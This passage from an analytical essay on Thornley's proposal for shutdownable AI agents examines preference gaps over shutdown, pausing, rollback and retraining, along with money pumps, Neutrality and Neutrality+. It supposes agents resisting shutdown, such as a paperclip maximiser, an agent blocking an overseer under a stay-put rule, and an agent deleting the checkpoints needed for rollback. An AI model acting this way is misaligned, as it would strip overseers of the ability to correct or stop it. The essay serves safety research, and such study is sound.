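Engineers see the same growth when they search for designs that do well on many objectives at once. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) measured it in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* using artificial problems. Each solution consisted of ten yes-or-no decisions, and each decision added a random amount to each objective. Less than 5% of solutions were undominated with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

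The recurrence for independent criteria fits these results fairly well. For seven objectives and the 1,024 possible solutions, it gives about 40% undominated. It fits better on small random samples of ten solutions, where Allmendinger and colleagues found about 30% undominated with two objectives, 50% with three and over 70% with four. The recurrence gives 29%, 51% and 69%. In a related test on pairs of solutions, they attribute small departures from the independent model to slight correlations between the objectives.

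Stronger correlations between criteria greatly change the number of undominated options. If two of five criteria always rank the options the same way, they count as one, and the expected number of undominated options out of 100 falls from 43.9 to 27.9. If all five agree, only one option is undominated. Conflicting criteria raise the number. Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013), in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, give the example of hotels, which tend to cost more near the beach. In the mildest version of their model, which removes the hotels that are both cheap and close, about √(πn) − 1 of n hotels are undominated. For 100 hotels, that is about 17, compared with 5 when price and distance are independent. With three conflicting criteria, the number is about 46, compared with 14 when the criteria are independent. When the trade-off is exact, so that a cheaper hotel is always farther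 from the beach, all 100 are undominated.

If an agent cares about speed, accuracy and cost, its options are probably more like the hotels than like options with independent scores, at least once its designers have removed those that are bad at everything.

### Why the two structures give different answers

Two agents can have the same chance of finding two options comparable but different numbers of undominated options. That chance is 1/16 both for an agent with 16 equally likely records and for an agent with five independent criteria. Out of 100 options, the first agent has about 16 undominated and the second has about 44. Out of 10,000, the first still has 16 and the second has about 426.

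This is because records divide the options into separate blocks. Any two options in a block are comparable, so each block has a single undominated option. Criteria create no such blocks, so one option may dominate two others that are not comparable with each other, and a new option can be undominated without displacing any of the old ones.

An option that is worse than some other on every criterion never survives in the second structure, but a terrible option can survive in the first if it is the only one in its record. In the second structure, an ice cream beats every other flavour if both its scores are raised far enough, whereas in the first, no improvement can overcome a gap between records. Thornley calls the ice cream preferences locally incomplete and those of a POST agent globally incomplete.

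Gaps for pausing, rollback and retraining belong to the first structure. Adding a gap for pausing multiplies the number of records by the number of pause patterns but doesn't add a criterion for the agent to satisfy. Out of 100 options, 85 stay undominated with 300 evenly spread records, and the number could be 11 with very uneven ones. Treating four kinds of gap as four criteria would wrongly predict 28.

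### A large undominated set is not yet indecision

An agent with 85 undominated options may still act promptly and consistently, depending on its rule for choosing among them. It could draw lots once and carry out the result. It could also continue with what it is already doing unless it prefers something else, though Thornley points out that some choices have no obvious status quo. If it drew lots again every few minutes, it might spend the day starting tasks and abandoning them, even with the same preferences and undominated options.

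Optimisation researchers usually want such a rule to narrow the set. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) argues that when most solutions are undominated, a search needs some further way to rank them. It also warns that constantly favouring certain objectives may make the search miss better solutions.

A further ranking carries a more serious risk for an agent with gaps between records. Suppose designers tell the fact-finding agent to break deadlocks by taking whichever undominated option yields the most facts. Running longer usually yields more facts, so the agent would reliably choose late shutdowns. On Thornley's behavioural definition, that is a preference for late shutdown, which the gaps were meant to remove.

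A random draw avoids this problem, but how good the result is depends on how many options share each record. If there are 100 options and the number of facts an option yields is unrelated to its record, then with 10 records, a random draw from the undominated options yields more facts, on average, than about 90% of all options. With 300 records, it yields more than 53%, which is hardly better than drawing from the whole list.

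## Do rules that block money pumps still leave the agent useful?

An agent can settle a single choice with a random draw, but if it draws afresh at every choice, it can lose something it wanted. In the basic money pump, the fact-finding agent swaps a noon shutdown with five facts for a midnight shutdown with five, then swaps that for a noon shutdown with four. Several published rules prevent this loss, but under these rules losses are defined by the agent's own preferences, and an agent with many gaps may have no preference about things that matter a great deal to its user.

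To keep the rules simple, assume that the agent knows exactly what each option leads to.

### Refusing anything worse than a past offer

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that an agent refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. The fact-finding agent may still give up a noon shutdown for a midnight one, but it then refuses a noon shutdown with four facts and keeps the midnight one.

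Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leaving it with Z, which it likes even less. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer X to both. But an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X, so it never faces the choice.

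An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming can end up in that position. Thornley blames the agent's ignorance rather than its preference gaps. That seems fair, because an agent with complete preferences can also turn down an option and then find only worse ones left.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in 1990. A resolute agent considers all its available plans at the start, picks one that leads to an undominated result, and carries it out even if it would later have chosen differently. In the pump, the agent can plan to keep noon with five facts, swap once, or swap twice. It prefers the result of keeping to that of swapping twice, so it plans either to keep or to swap once, and sticks to that plan.

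According to *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), a decision maker who chooses resolutely can always achieve an undominated strategy, but it is doubtful whether people are psychologically able to choose this way. The paper treats a person at different times as separate selves, who cooperate by ruling out certain decisions in advance or by following an earlier self's recommendations up to a point.

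Software may not have this difficulty, because a program can store its plan and check each action against it. But a rollback would erase the plan along with the agent's other recent memories. Designers would have to keep the plan, or the list of refused offers that Thornley's rule needs, in storage that overseers don't roll back.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule that protects the agent from money pumps without requiring it to choose against its preferences. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that it ranks below another. It then eliminates any option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until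 there are no more to eliminate.

The extra step matters when preferences are not transitive. Richard Bradley's example is a teacher who knows students' marks only within a range.

| Student | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol tie, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Nobody ranks above Carol, so she is undominated, but Strong Maximality eliminates her because she ties with Bob, who loses to Ann. This extra elimination makes no difference for an agent that ranks options consistently within each intervention record and has gaps between records.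 Its preferences are transitive, and Richard Bradley proves that for transitive preferences the rule allows exactly the undominated options.

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this test to plans. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that pass the test now and picks one that was not worse than another available plan at an earlier point. When the agent is offered noon with four facts, both accepting and refusing pass the test. But at the start of the day the agent preferred keeping noon with five to finishing at noon with four, so it refuses.

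Petersen proves two guarantees for agents that know what lies ahead. The first is that no series of offers can compel the agent, through its own preferences, to accept a sure loss. The second is that no series can leave it free to accept one, as the basic pump does. Strong Maximality alone secures the first, even for an agent that never looks ahead. The second needs the comparison with earlier plans. For example, an agent choosing between mint and pistachio could normally pick either, but if it has just passed up mint choc chip, it should refuse the mint, which it can't tell from the two current options alone.

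The proofs assume that the agent has finitely many plans, that its preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, and that they contain no loops. In a loop, the agent likes each option at least as much as the next, strictly prefers at least one option to the next, and likes the last at least as much as the first. Retraining changes the agent's preferences, so for an agent with a retraining gap, the guarantees seem to hold only between one retraining and the next.

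### Keeping the current option

An agent could also follow a "stay-put rule" and refuse every trade unless it prefers what is on offer. The economist Michael Mandler discussed a rule of this kind in 2005, and John Wentworth described one in a 2019 essay quoted in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth imagined an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. Under the stay-put rule, the fact-finding agent refuses the midnight shutdown, so the pump never starts.

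| Rule | Offer of midnight with five facts | Offer of noon with four facts | What the agent needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thornley's rule | May accept | Refuses | A memory of what it turned down |
| Resolute choice | Accepts if its plan includes this | Refuses | A plan and the ability to keep it |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | May accept | Refuses | Knowledge of its present and earlier plans |
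| Stay-put rule | Refuses | Never gets it | A clear current option |

The stay-put rule needs no memory or foresight, since every trade the agent makes is an improvement. But the agent can miss gains. Suppose it has a noon shutdown with four facts and can get noon with five only by first trading for midnight with five. It refuses the first trade because it doesn't prefer midnight with five to what it has, so it stays at four facts. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley describes a "Caprice Rule" that avoids this. The agent rejects any series of trades if another available series leads to something it prefers, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. This prevents both the missed gain and the original pump.

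The stay-put rule could also be dangerous, depending on what counts as the current option. Suppose the agent expects to run until midnight and an overseer comes to switch it off at noon. The agent lets the overseer go ahead if its current option is whatever happens when it does nothing. But if its current option is the midnight shutdown, it follows the rule by keeping that option, which means blocking the overseer if it can.

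### Is it irrational to honour a past choice?

The first three rules let past options affect later choices, which Gustafsson's argument for completeness rules out. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats the loss of an option that is no longer available as a sunk cost, which a rational agent ignores.

Gustafsson examines six accounts of how an agent might stay resolute and rejects them all. If the agent follows its plan while preferring to deviate, it acts irrationally. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it gives up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. If adopting a plan makes it unable to deviate, it no longer faces the same series of offers. An agent might also value sticking to plans as an end in itself, but Gustafsson sees no good reason why it should. In the account closest to Thornley's and Petersen's rules, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson's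 milder objection to this account is that the agent doesn't prefer the plan to the alternative, so it's hard to see why taking the alternative would be irrational.

If the agent is always allowed to deviate, it can't rely on its own later choices, and Gustafsson uses this to build a money pump that forces it to lose. Suppose the agent has a noon shutdown with five facts and will get up to four offers. If it refuses one, it gets the next, and if it refuses all four, it keeps what it has.

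1. Noon with four facts
2. Noon with three facts
3. Midnight with five facts
4. Midnight with four facts

At the last offer, the agent might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing five facts at midnight could therefore leave it with four facts at midnight, and could not lead to anything it prefers to five at midnight, so it would accept as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between three facts at noon and five at midnight, and the agent might again go either way. So at the first offer, refusing could leave it with three facts at noon and could not lead to anything it prefers to four at noon. It accepts four facts at noon, although it could have kept five at noon by refusing every offer.

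Thornley's rule blocks this reasoning. After refusing noon with four facts, the agent will never take noon with three, and after refusing midnight with five, it will never take midnight with four. It can therefore count on finishing with five facts and has no reason to accept the first offer. This protection works only if the agent knows it will follow the rule later.

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends this sort of consistency as rational. In the paper's main example, which comes from Brian Hedden, you can't compare a safari with a scuba holiday. On Monday you put $50 in the box with the tickets for one of them, and on Tuesday you choose a box. On Tuesday you have no preference between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday without it, yet it seems foolish to put money in one box and take the other. Bradley answers that preferences settle some choices and leave others open,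 and that honouring earlier commitments is a reasonable way to settle the open ones. You have no preference against doing so, and the general policy is beneficial, much as regular exercise is even though no single session matters much. A commitment can also be implicit, just as people who assert something are committed to consequences they haven't worked out, so the agent can handle an offer consistently without having planned for it.

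Designers of AI agents can largely avoid this debate. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires rather than what advanced AI agents will be like. Gustafsson even says that a related argument, against circular preferences, isn't meant to show that avoiding them is useful. If designers can build an agent that reliably keeps its plans, nobody will pump it in this way, even if a philosopher would call it irrational. We don't yet know whether training can produce that reliability.

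### An agent that avoids every loss and still fails its user

Suppose an agent with a preference gap for pausing is doing a job that will make $100 for its user with no pauses. It can switch to a job that makes $10 with one pause, and from there to a job that makes $1 with two. Each outcome involves a different number of pauses, so the agent has no preference among them.

Thornley's rule allows both switches, because the agent never turns down anything it prefers to what it takes. A resolute agent may adopt the plan that ends with $1 and carry it out. Dynamic Strong Maximality allows the same plan, since the agent doesn't prefer either of the other plans. The user still ends up $99 worse off, even though all the guarantees against sure losses hold.

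The user's average result depends on how the agent settles open choices. If it tosses a fair coin at each switch, it makes $100 half the time, $10 a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time, for an average of $52.75. If it instead picks one of the three plans at random at the start, the average is $37. Planning ahead lowers the average here because the $10 and $1 plans are then each as likely as the $100 plan.

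Adding gaps allows longer runs of losses. An agent that prefers more money within each record and follows one of these three rules can't take less money in a record where it has already turned down more. If every trade loses the user money, it therefore visits each record at most once. With the ten shutdown times from the earlier count, it can make at most nine losing trades in a row. Adding gaps for pausing, rollback and retraining raises the number of records to 300 and the limit to 299. Pauses make such runs easy to arrange, because nobody can undo a pause and each new one takes the agent to a record in which it may never have turned anything down.

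The stay-put rule prevents this, since the agent keeps the $100 job, but it can also leave an idle agent idle for a long time. Suppose the agent's current option is to find no facts, undergo no intervention and shut down at midnight. Someone offers it a research job that would yield 50 facts, with one pause for a safety check. The agent doesn't prefer the job to idleness, so it stays idle. If each offer is equally likely to come from any record, the agent refuses an average of nine offers with ten records, or 299 with 300 records, before it gets one with the same record as its current option.

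### A toy calculation

A simple, apparently unpublished model roughly illustrates how preference gaps affect a longer series of choices.

An agent holds one option at a time and keeps receiving offers. Each offer has a random quality between 0 and 1 and comes from one of N equally likely records. With no protective rule, the agent takes any better offer from the same record as its current option, refuses any worse one, and accepts offers from other records half the time, whatever their quality.

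Let F(x) be the long-run share of time in which the agent's option has quality x or lower. Moves up past x must eventually balance moves down past x. An agent below x gets an offer above x with probability 1 − x. It always accepts if the offer is from its own record and accepts half the time otherwise, so upward moves happen at the rate F(x)(1 − x)(N + 1)/2N. Downward moves require an offer from another record, and happen at the rate (1 − F(x))x(N − 1)/2N. Setting the two rates equal gives

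F(x) = (N − 1)x / (N + 1 − 2x).

The long-run average quality is 1 minus the area under this curve between 0 and 1.

The same stream of offers also tests Thornley's rule. An agent following the rule accepts an offer from another record only half the time, and only if the offer beats everything it has already turned down from that record. Its current option is therefore always the best offer it has had from that record. The best of k random offers has an average quality of k/(k + 1).

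| Records | Average quality with no rule, in the long run | Average quality with Thornley's rule, after 1,000 offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A random offer has an average quality of 0.5, so with ten records the agent with no rule does hardly better than if it ignored quality. Most of the harm comes from the preference gap over shutdown times. Going from 10 records to 300 lowers this agent's average quality by only another 0.03.

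Additional gaps matter more under Thornley's rule. After 1,000 offers, an agent with ten records has seen about 100 offers for each, so it has set a high standard for all of them. An agent with 300 records has seen only about three for each. It will eventually reach high quality too, but it needs about 30 times as many offers to set the same standards.

The model makes Thornley's rule look better than it would in practice, because offers from every record keep coming back. Real records accumulate, so after two pauses the agent can never return to a record with no pauses, and the standard it set there no longer protects the user. The agent with the $100 job could therefore follow the rule and still end up with $1.

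### Would the agent remove its own gaps?

These rules are of little use for shutdown if the agent would rather have complete preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell argue it would (a change from Wentworth's earlier view). They represent an agent with gaps as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it only if both want to. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. As a pair, they therefore have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

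Before any offers arrive, John and David sign a contract. John will sometimes allow a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David will sometimes allow a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They decide at random whether each concession applies, with the odds set so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. This makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, which both want. If both concessions always apply, the pair prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, so the preference gaps disappear.

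Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. An agent with a gap over shutdown times has many such triples, for example noon with four facts, noon with five and midnight with five. If the argument holds, the agent has a reason to replace its gaps with preferences, possibly including preferences about when it shuts down.

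Thornley replies in the comments that the contract helps only because John and David follow the stay-put rule. An agent using the Caprice Rule would go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without a contract, so it gains nothing from one. Wentworth answers that an agent usually doesn't know in advance which trades it will get. Thornley says that the agent can plan using its estimate of the chances, and that missing a possible gain it is unaware of gives it no reason to change its preferences.

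I think Thornley has the stronger argument about the agent's own motives, but two difficulties remain. First, Thornley concedes that the agent may be indifferent to completing its preferences, so it would have no reason to protect its gaps either. Second, the pressure to complete them may come from outside the agent. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that a designer or a training process could shape a short-sighted agent to suit future trades. Training that rewards good results could fill in the gaps even if the agent gained nothing from it.

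Repeated choice might also gradually remove the preference gaps, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose an agent using Thornley's rule turns down an unpaused day worth $100. Later, it unexpectedly has to choose between an unpaused day worth $50 and a paused day worth $1. The rule forbids the $50 day because the agent has already turned down a better one, so it takes the $1 day, which costs the user $49. It would make the same choice every time, which looks like a preference for the paused day under Thornley's behavioural definition.

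*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. The agent picks a whole plan at the start, and it could have picked any acceptable plan. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it still chose the hay arbitrarily. The choice stays equally open when the agent is surprised by further choices among outcomes it already knew about. Trammelling can occur when new outcomes appear, as in the $50 case, but Petersen proves a limit on it for agents whose options divide into groups, where any pair is comparable within a group but not across groups.

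Intervention records divide options in this way. Petersen's result then guarantees that the agent stays free to choose among at least one option per record, the best in each. More gaps therefore leave more options that trammelling can't rule out. But with 10,000 options and 300 records, the guarantee covers only 300 options, and the agent may rarely get to choose between two of them.

Wentworth objects in the comments on Petersen's essay that if the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, trammelling has still happened, just all at once. Someone trying to shut the agent down cares about what it does, and it may have picked a plan that keeps the shutdown button from being pressed. Petersen replies that the agent's initial openness to different plans matters because it shows that the agent has no preference between them, and that Thornley's other conditions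 are supposed to stop it from tampering with the button. Both points seem right. Dynamic Strong Maximality protects the agent from money pumps, but it can't make the agent safe to shut down without those other conditions.

As the number of records grows, fewer options share one, so the agent has more preference gaps but fewer preferences that an internal bargain could help it satisfy. This happens even though the number of pairs of sub-agents rises. If each record has its own sub-agent, as John and David each have their own tastes, there are 45 pairs with ten records and 44,850 with 300. Every bargain of Wentworth and Lorell's kind has to move the agent from a worse option to a better one in the same record, with an option from another record as a stepping stone. If 100 options fall at random into N equally likely records, the expected number of such triples is 485,100 × (N − 1)/N², which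 is about 121,000 with two records, 44,000 with ten and 1,600 with 300.

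## Can an agent with many gaps decide firmly when outcomes are uncertain?

If there are 300 intervention records and an agent knows which one each of its 100 options leads to, 85 of those options may be undominated. Real agents rarely know this. Whatever an agent does, overseers might pause it or leave it alone, so each action is a lottery over many records. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley argues that an agent with gaps between all shutdown times can choose firmly under such uncertainty. The result covers only shutdown times, so applying it to records is extrapolation, and some steps of the argument carry over much more easily than others.

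### From trajectories to lotteries

POST rules out preferences between trajectories with different shutdown times but doesn't cover lotteries. Thornley therefore derives a further condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). Under POSL, an agent can prefer one lottery to another only if both give positive probability to exactly the same shutdown times, though the probabilities can differ. For example, an action with a 1% chance of shutdown at noon and a 99% chance at midnight is comparable with one that reverses these odds, but not with one that makes shutdown at midnight certain.

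For lotteries with no shutdown times in common, the proof uses Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Under POST, the agent has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times, so it has no preference between these lotteries.

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the philosopher Harvey Lederman proves that, under natural constraints on incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, the standard axiom that mixing the same third lottery into two others never changes which one an agent prefers. Lederman considers outcomes that score (4, −2) and (−2, 4) on two criteria. A fifty-fifty lottery between them averages 1 on each criterion, which looks better than a certain (0, 0). But neither outcome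 beats (0, 0) on both criteria, so under Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one outcome to another only when it is better on both can't prefer the lottery.

Lotteries that share only some of their shutdown times are harder, because some preferences between them look natural. Suppose a money-making agent can choose either $3 and a noon shutdown for certain, or a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 and a noon shutdown and a one-third chance of $5 and a midnight shutdown. The certain option is better two-thirds of the time and never worse. Thornley shows that preferences of this kind would form a cycle. The same table works for pauses, with three equally likely states and an agent that has a gap between paused and unpaused lives.

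| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $3, unpaused | $3, unpaused | $3, unpaused |
| B | $2, unpaused | $2, unpaused | $5, paused |
| C | $1, unpaused | $4, paused | $4, paused |
| D | $3, paused | $3, paused | $3, paused |
| E | $5, unpaused | $2, paused | $2, paused |
| F | $4, unpaused | $4, unpaused | $1, paused |

The agent prefers A to B in states 1 and 2 and has a gap between them in state 3. For each of the pairs B and C, C and D, D and E, E and F, and F and A, the agent likewise prefers the first option in two states and the second in none. An agent that preferred the better option overall in every such case would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on back to A. Thornley assumes that preferences never form a circle, and that an agent with any preferences between lotteries that share only some shutdown times would have these especially clear ones. Together,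 these assumptions imply that the agent has no preferences between such lotteries. With more states, the argument also covers cases where one option is better in almost every state.

Designers don't have to rely on this proof. Thornley notes that they could train an agent to satisfy POSL directly, with the same method as for POST.

### Refusing to pay for a shift

The next step needs the assumption behind the ice cream wheel, which Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose one lottery is a mixture of several parts among which the agent has no preference. A second lottery has matching parts, each no better than its counterpart and at least one worse. The agent then prefers the first lottery, whatever probabilities the two lotteries give their parts, as long as each probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

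Thornley offers two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. First, if you happily let the wheel pick your flavour on Monday, when you could have chosen one yourself, it would be odd to bribe the seller to bias the wheel on Tuesday. Second, ordinary training should discourage such bribes. If a coffee-fetching robot is equally likely to get either of two identical cups and pays the barista to favour the right-hand one, it wastes the user's money, and training will correct it.

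The argument from training is weaker for interventions. It depends on the assumption that when an agent chooses at random between two outcomes, the user probably doesn't care which one occurs. That is true of identical cups, but designers would train a POST agent to choose at random between short and long lives even though users often prefer the long ones. The same goes for pauses, which take up users' time. Training that rewards finished work could teach the agent to give up something else to avoid them.

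POSL rules out any preference between parts of a lottery with different shutdown times, so the assumption implies Neutrality in its exact form. If one action is at least as good as another given every possible shutdown time, and better given at least one, the agent reliably chooses the first action.

### Allow or resist

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and expects humans to try to shut it down. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

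| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, while a neutral agent allows it because doing so gives the agent one more paperclip whenever shutdown comes. *Towards shutdownable agents* tests language models on choices of this form, in which interfering raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50.

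Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to an argument for tax evasion, that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you'll be better off with the money whether or not you end up in jail. This is a bad argument because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar example, in which you can pay $10 to have someone protect your car. Refusing is a mistake because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The paperclip agent, by contrast, doesn't prefer two paperclips and a late shutdown to one paperclip and an early shutdown, so it loses nothing it cares about by making an early shutdown more likely.

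This answers the objection that the agent is irrational, but the user may still lose a lot. Suppose the user gets $1 if shutdown comes early and either $2 or $10 if shutdown comes late. Given late shutdown, the chance of $10 is 50% if the agent allowed shutdown and 49% if it resisted. With the same shutdown probabilities as before, resisting raises the user's chance of getting at least $2 from 10% to 90%, and the chance of getting $10 from 5% to 44%. A neutral agent still allows shutdown, because resisting lowers the chance of $10 given late shutdown by one percentage point.

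In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a principle that this kind of choice violates. The principle is that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people an unambiguously better prospect and everyone else an equally good one. They show that this principle and Negative Dominance, with modest further assumptions, rule out many forms of incompleteness in what is morally or prudentially better. An agent's preferences don't have to match what is better for people, so POST agents remain possible. But a neutral agent that otherwise serves its user faithfully will sometimes violate the principle.

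### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality alone often leaves the agent undecided. In another of Thornley's examples, a money-making agent can either exploit what it has or invest. Exploiting makes $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, while investing makes nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late. Each option is better for one of the shutdown times, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, even if a late shutdown is 99% likely.

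This happens more often as the number of possibilities grows. Under Neutrality alone, each possible shutdown time acts like a criterion on which one option must match or beat another to dominate it. If an option's result at one time were unrelated to its results at the others, about 94 of 100 options would be undominated with ten shutdown times, and practically all of them with 300 records. Real results would be more closely related, since working diligently in the morning helps no matter when the agent stops. But uncertainty on its own doesn't make an agent decisive.

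Neutrality+ lets such an agent decide firmly. The agent works out each option's expected utility given each possible shutdown time, adds these numbers up without weighting them by how likely each time is, and chooses the option with the highest total. If a dollar counts equally at both shutdown times, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

Adding utilities across shutdown times needs a common scale. The agent's preferences within each shutdown time fix a utility function for that time, but they don't determine how a dollar gained by noon compares with a dollar gained by midnight. Thornley fixes this with what he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider two lotteries:

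- a 50% chance of an early shutdown with $1 and a 50% chance of a late shutdown with $0
- a 50% chance of an early shutdown with $0 and a 50% chance of a late shutdown with $1

If the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries, the extra dollar has the same utility in both cases. Designers can produce this indifference by training the agent to choose at random between them, and then to reliably choose whichever one improves. For example, it should always take the first lottery if its $1 becomes $2. Without this second step, the random choice might reflect a preference gap rather than indifference.

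The investing example illustrates the proof. Investing yields $0 if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, written (0, 3), while exploiting yields $1 either way, written (1, 1).

1. Take a lottery that is slightly worse than investing but still has a higher total than exploiting, such as (0, 2.50), with early and late shutdown equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to it.
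2. Move $1.20 from the late case to the early one, which gives (1.20, 1.30). By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this change.
3. The new lottery is better than exploiting in both cases. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to exploiting.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to exploiting.

With more than two shutdown times, the agent must also stay indifferent when designers move utility between two times and leave the others unchanged. Thornley ensures this with a weak version of Independence, which says that if two lotteries have the same probabilities of each shutdown time, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between mixtures of each with the same third lottery. He can't use full Independence, because neutral agents violate it.

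Even this weak version is too strong in the January 2026 text, because the text allows any third lottery. The agent is indifferent between the two lotteries in the list above. Suppose each is mixed half and half with a lottery that gives an early shutdown and $0 for certain. In the first mixture, an early shutdown now brings $1 only a third of the time, so the total is about 0.33. In the second, a late shutdown still always brings $1, so the total is 1. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ prefers the second mixture, but the condition requires it to be indifferent.

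A narrower condition fixes the problem by requiring the third lottery either to share no shutdown times with the other two or to give each time the same probability as they do. Thornley's proofs use only these kinds of mixtures, so Neutrality+ still follows.

### What happens to the undominated options?

Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over all lotteries with the same possible shutdown times. Each option has a single total, so only the best of 100 options is undominated, barring ties. The same holds with 300 records instead of ten shutdown times, if every option leaves every record possible. The three-option money pump also disappears, because it requires a preference gap between available options. The large undominated set appears only when the agent can rule out some records for some options.

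So the preference gaps matter mostly during training. Designers create them by offering the agent choices between shutdown times that are certain, and the gaps later lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of those times. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes the related point that an agent can be unconcerned in general about shifts in shutdown probabilities only if it has gaps between shutdown times. A neutral agent thus avoids most of the indecision that its preferences seem to imply, but only if it never believes that a shutdown time is possible under one action and impossible under another.

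### Replacing shutdown times with records

The step to Neutrality+, like the proof of Neutrality, works just as well for records. The Ramsey Yardstick can compare a dollar in a week that includes a rollback to a dollar in a week that doesn't. If the list of records is finite and the agent maximises expected utility within each record, the extended agent satisfies a version of Neutrality+ in which it adds up utilities over records.

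The practical demands are much greater, though.

| Requirement | Gap for shutdown only | All four gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibilities that every action must leave open | 10 | 300 |
| Relative utility scales to fix | 9 | 299 |
| Possibilities in which resisting must never be better than allowing | 10 | 300 |

### Does every action leave every record possible?

Suppose the fact-finding agent can delete the checkpoints that its overseers need for a rollback. If it thinks deletion makes rollback impossible, deleting the checkpoints and keeping them lead to different sets of possible records. Under POSL, the agent then has no preference between deleting and keeping them, and sometimes deletes them. It might do so even if deletion took hours and gained it nothing.

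Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every shutdown time at least a tiny probability, whichever action it takes. An agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way, by conditioning on evidence, can never raise a probability from zero. If it gave no chance to a midnight shutdown, it would still rule one out even if God announced it. It would also accept absurd bets, such as losing a farm if shutdown comes at midnight and gaining nothing otherwise.

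The argument holds up fairly well for checkpoints, because overseers may have kept another copy, the deletion may have failed, or the agent may be wrong about which files matter. It also holds when past events have made some outcomes very unlikely. An agent that was paused yesterday can almost rule out a record without pauses, but this is equally true whichever action it takes, so its actions remain comparable.

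It is less convincing as a description of how real software handles remote possibilities. A planning program may consider only the most likely outcomes of each action and round the probabilities of the rest to zero, then restore an outcome when new evidence arrives. This is a sensible way to save computing time, and it doesn't leave the program stuck with a false belief. But the rounding can make the actions incomparable while the program is deciding.

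Small omissions matter more when there are more records. Suppose that, for each action, the agent has a 1% chance of overlooking each record, independently of the others. Two actions then have the same set of possible records about 82% of the time with ten records, but only about 0.25% of the time with 300. An agent that is firm about most choices when it has one gap would be undecided about nearly all of them when it has four.

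Designers could largely prevent this by giving the agent a fixed list of records and requiring it to treat each as possible. That is easy in a program with explicit probabilities, but a language model has no list of probabilities to edit, so designers would have to train it to choose as if it had one. Either way, the agent must estimate how each action would turn out in every record on the list, however unlikely, and those estimates can be unreliable.

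### Does resisting always cost something?

Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting is worse for the agent in some way. Thornley makes this precise in a condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly. For each way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that leaves the same shutdown times possible, is at least as good for the agent given each of those times, and is better given at least one. When this condition holds, a neutral agent that chooses only undominated options never resists.

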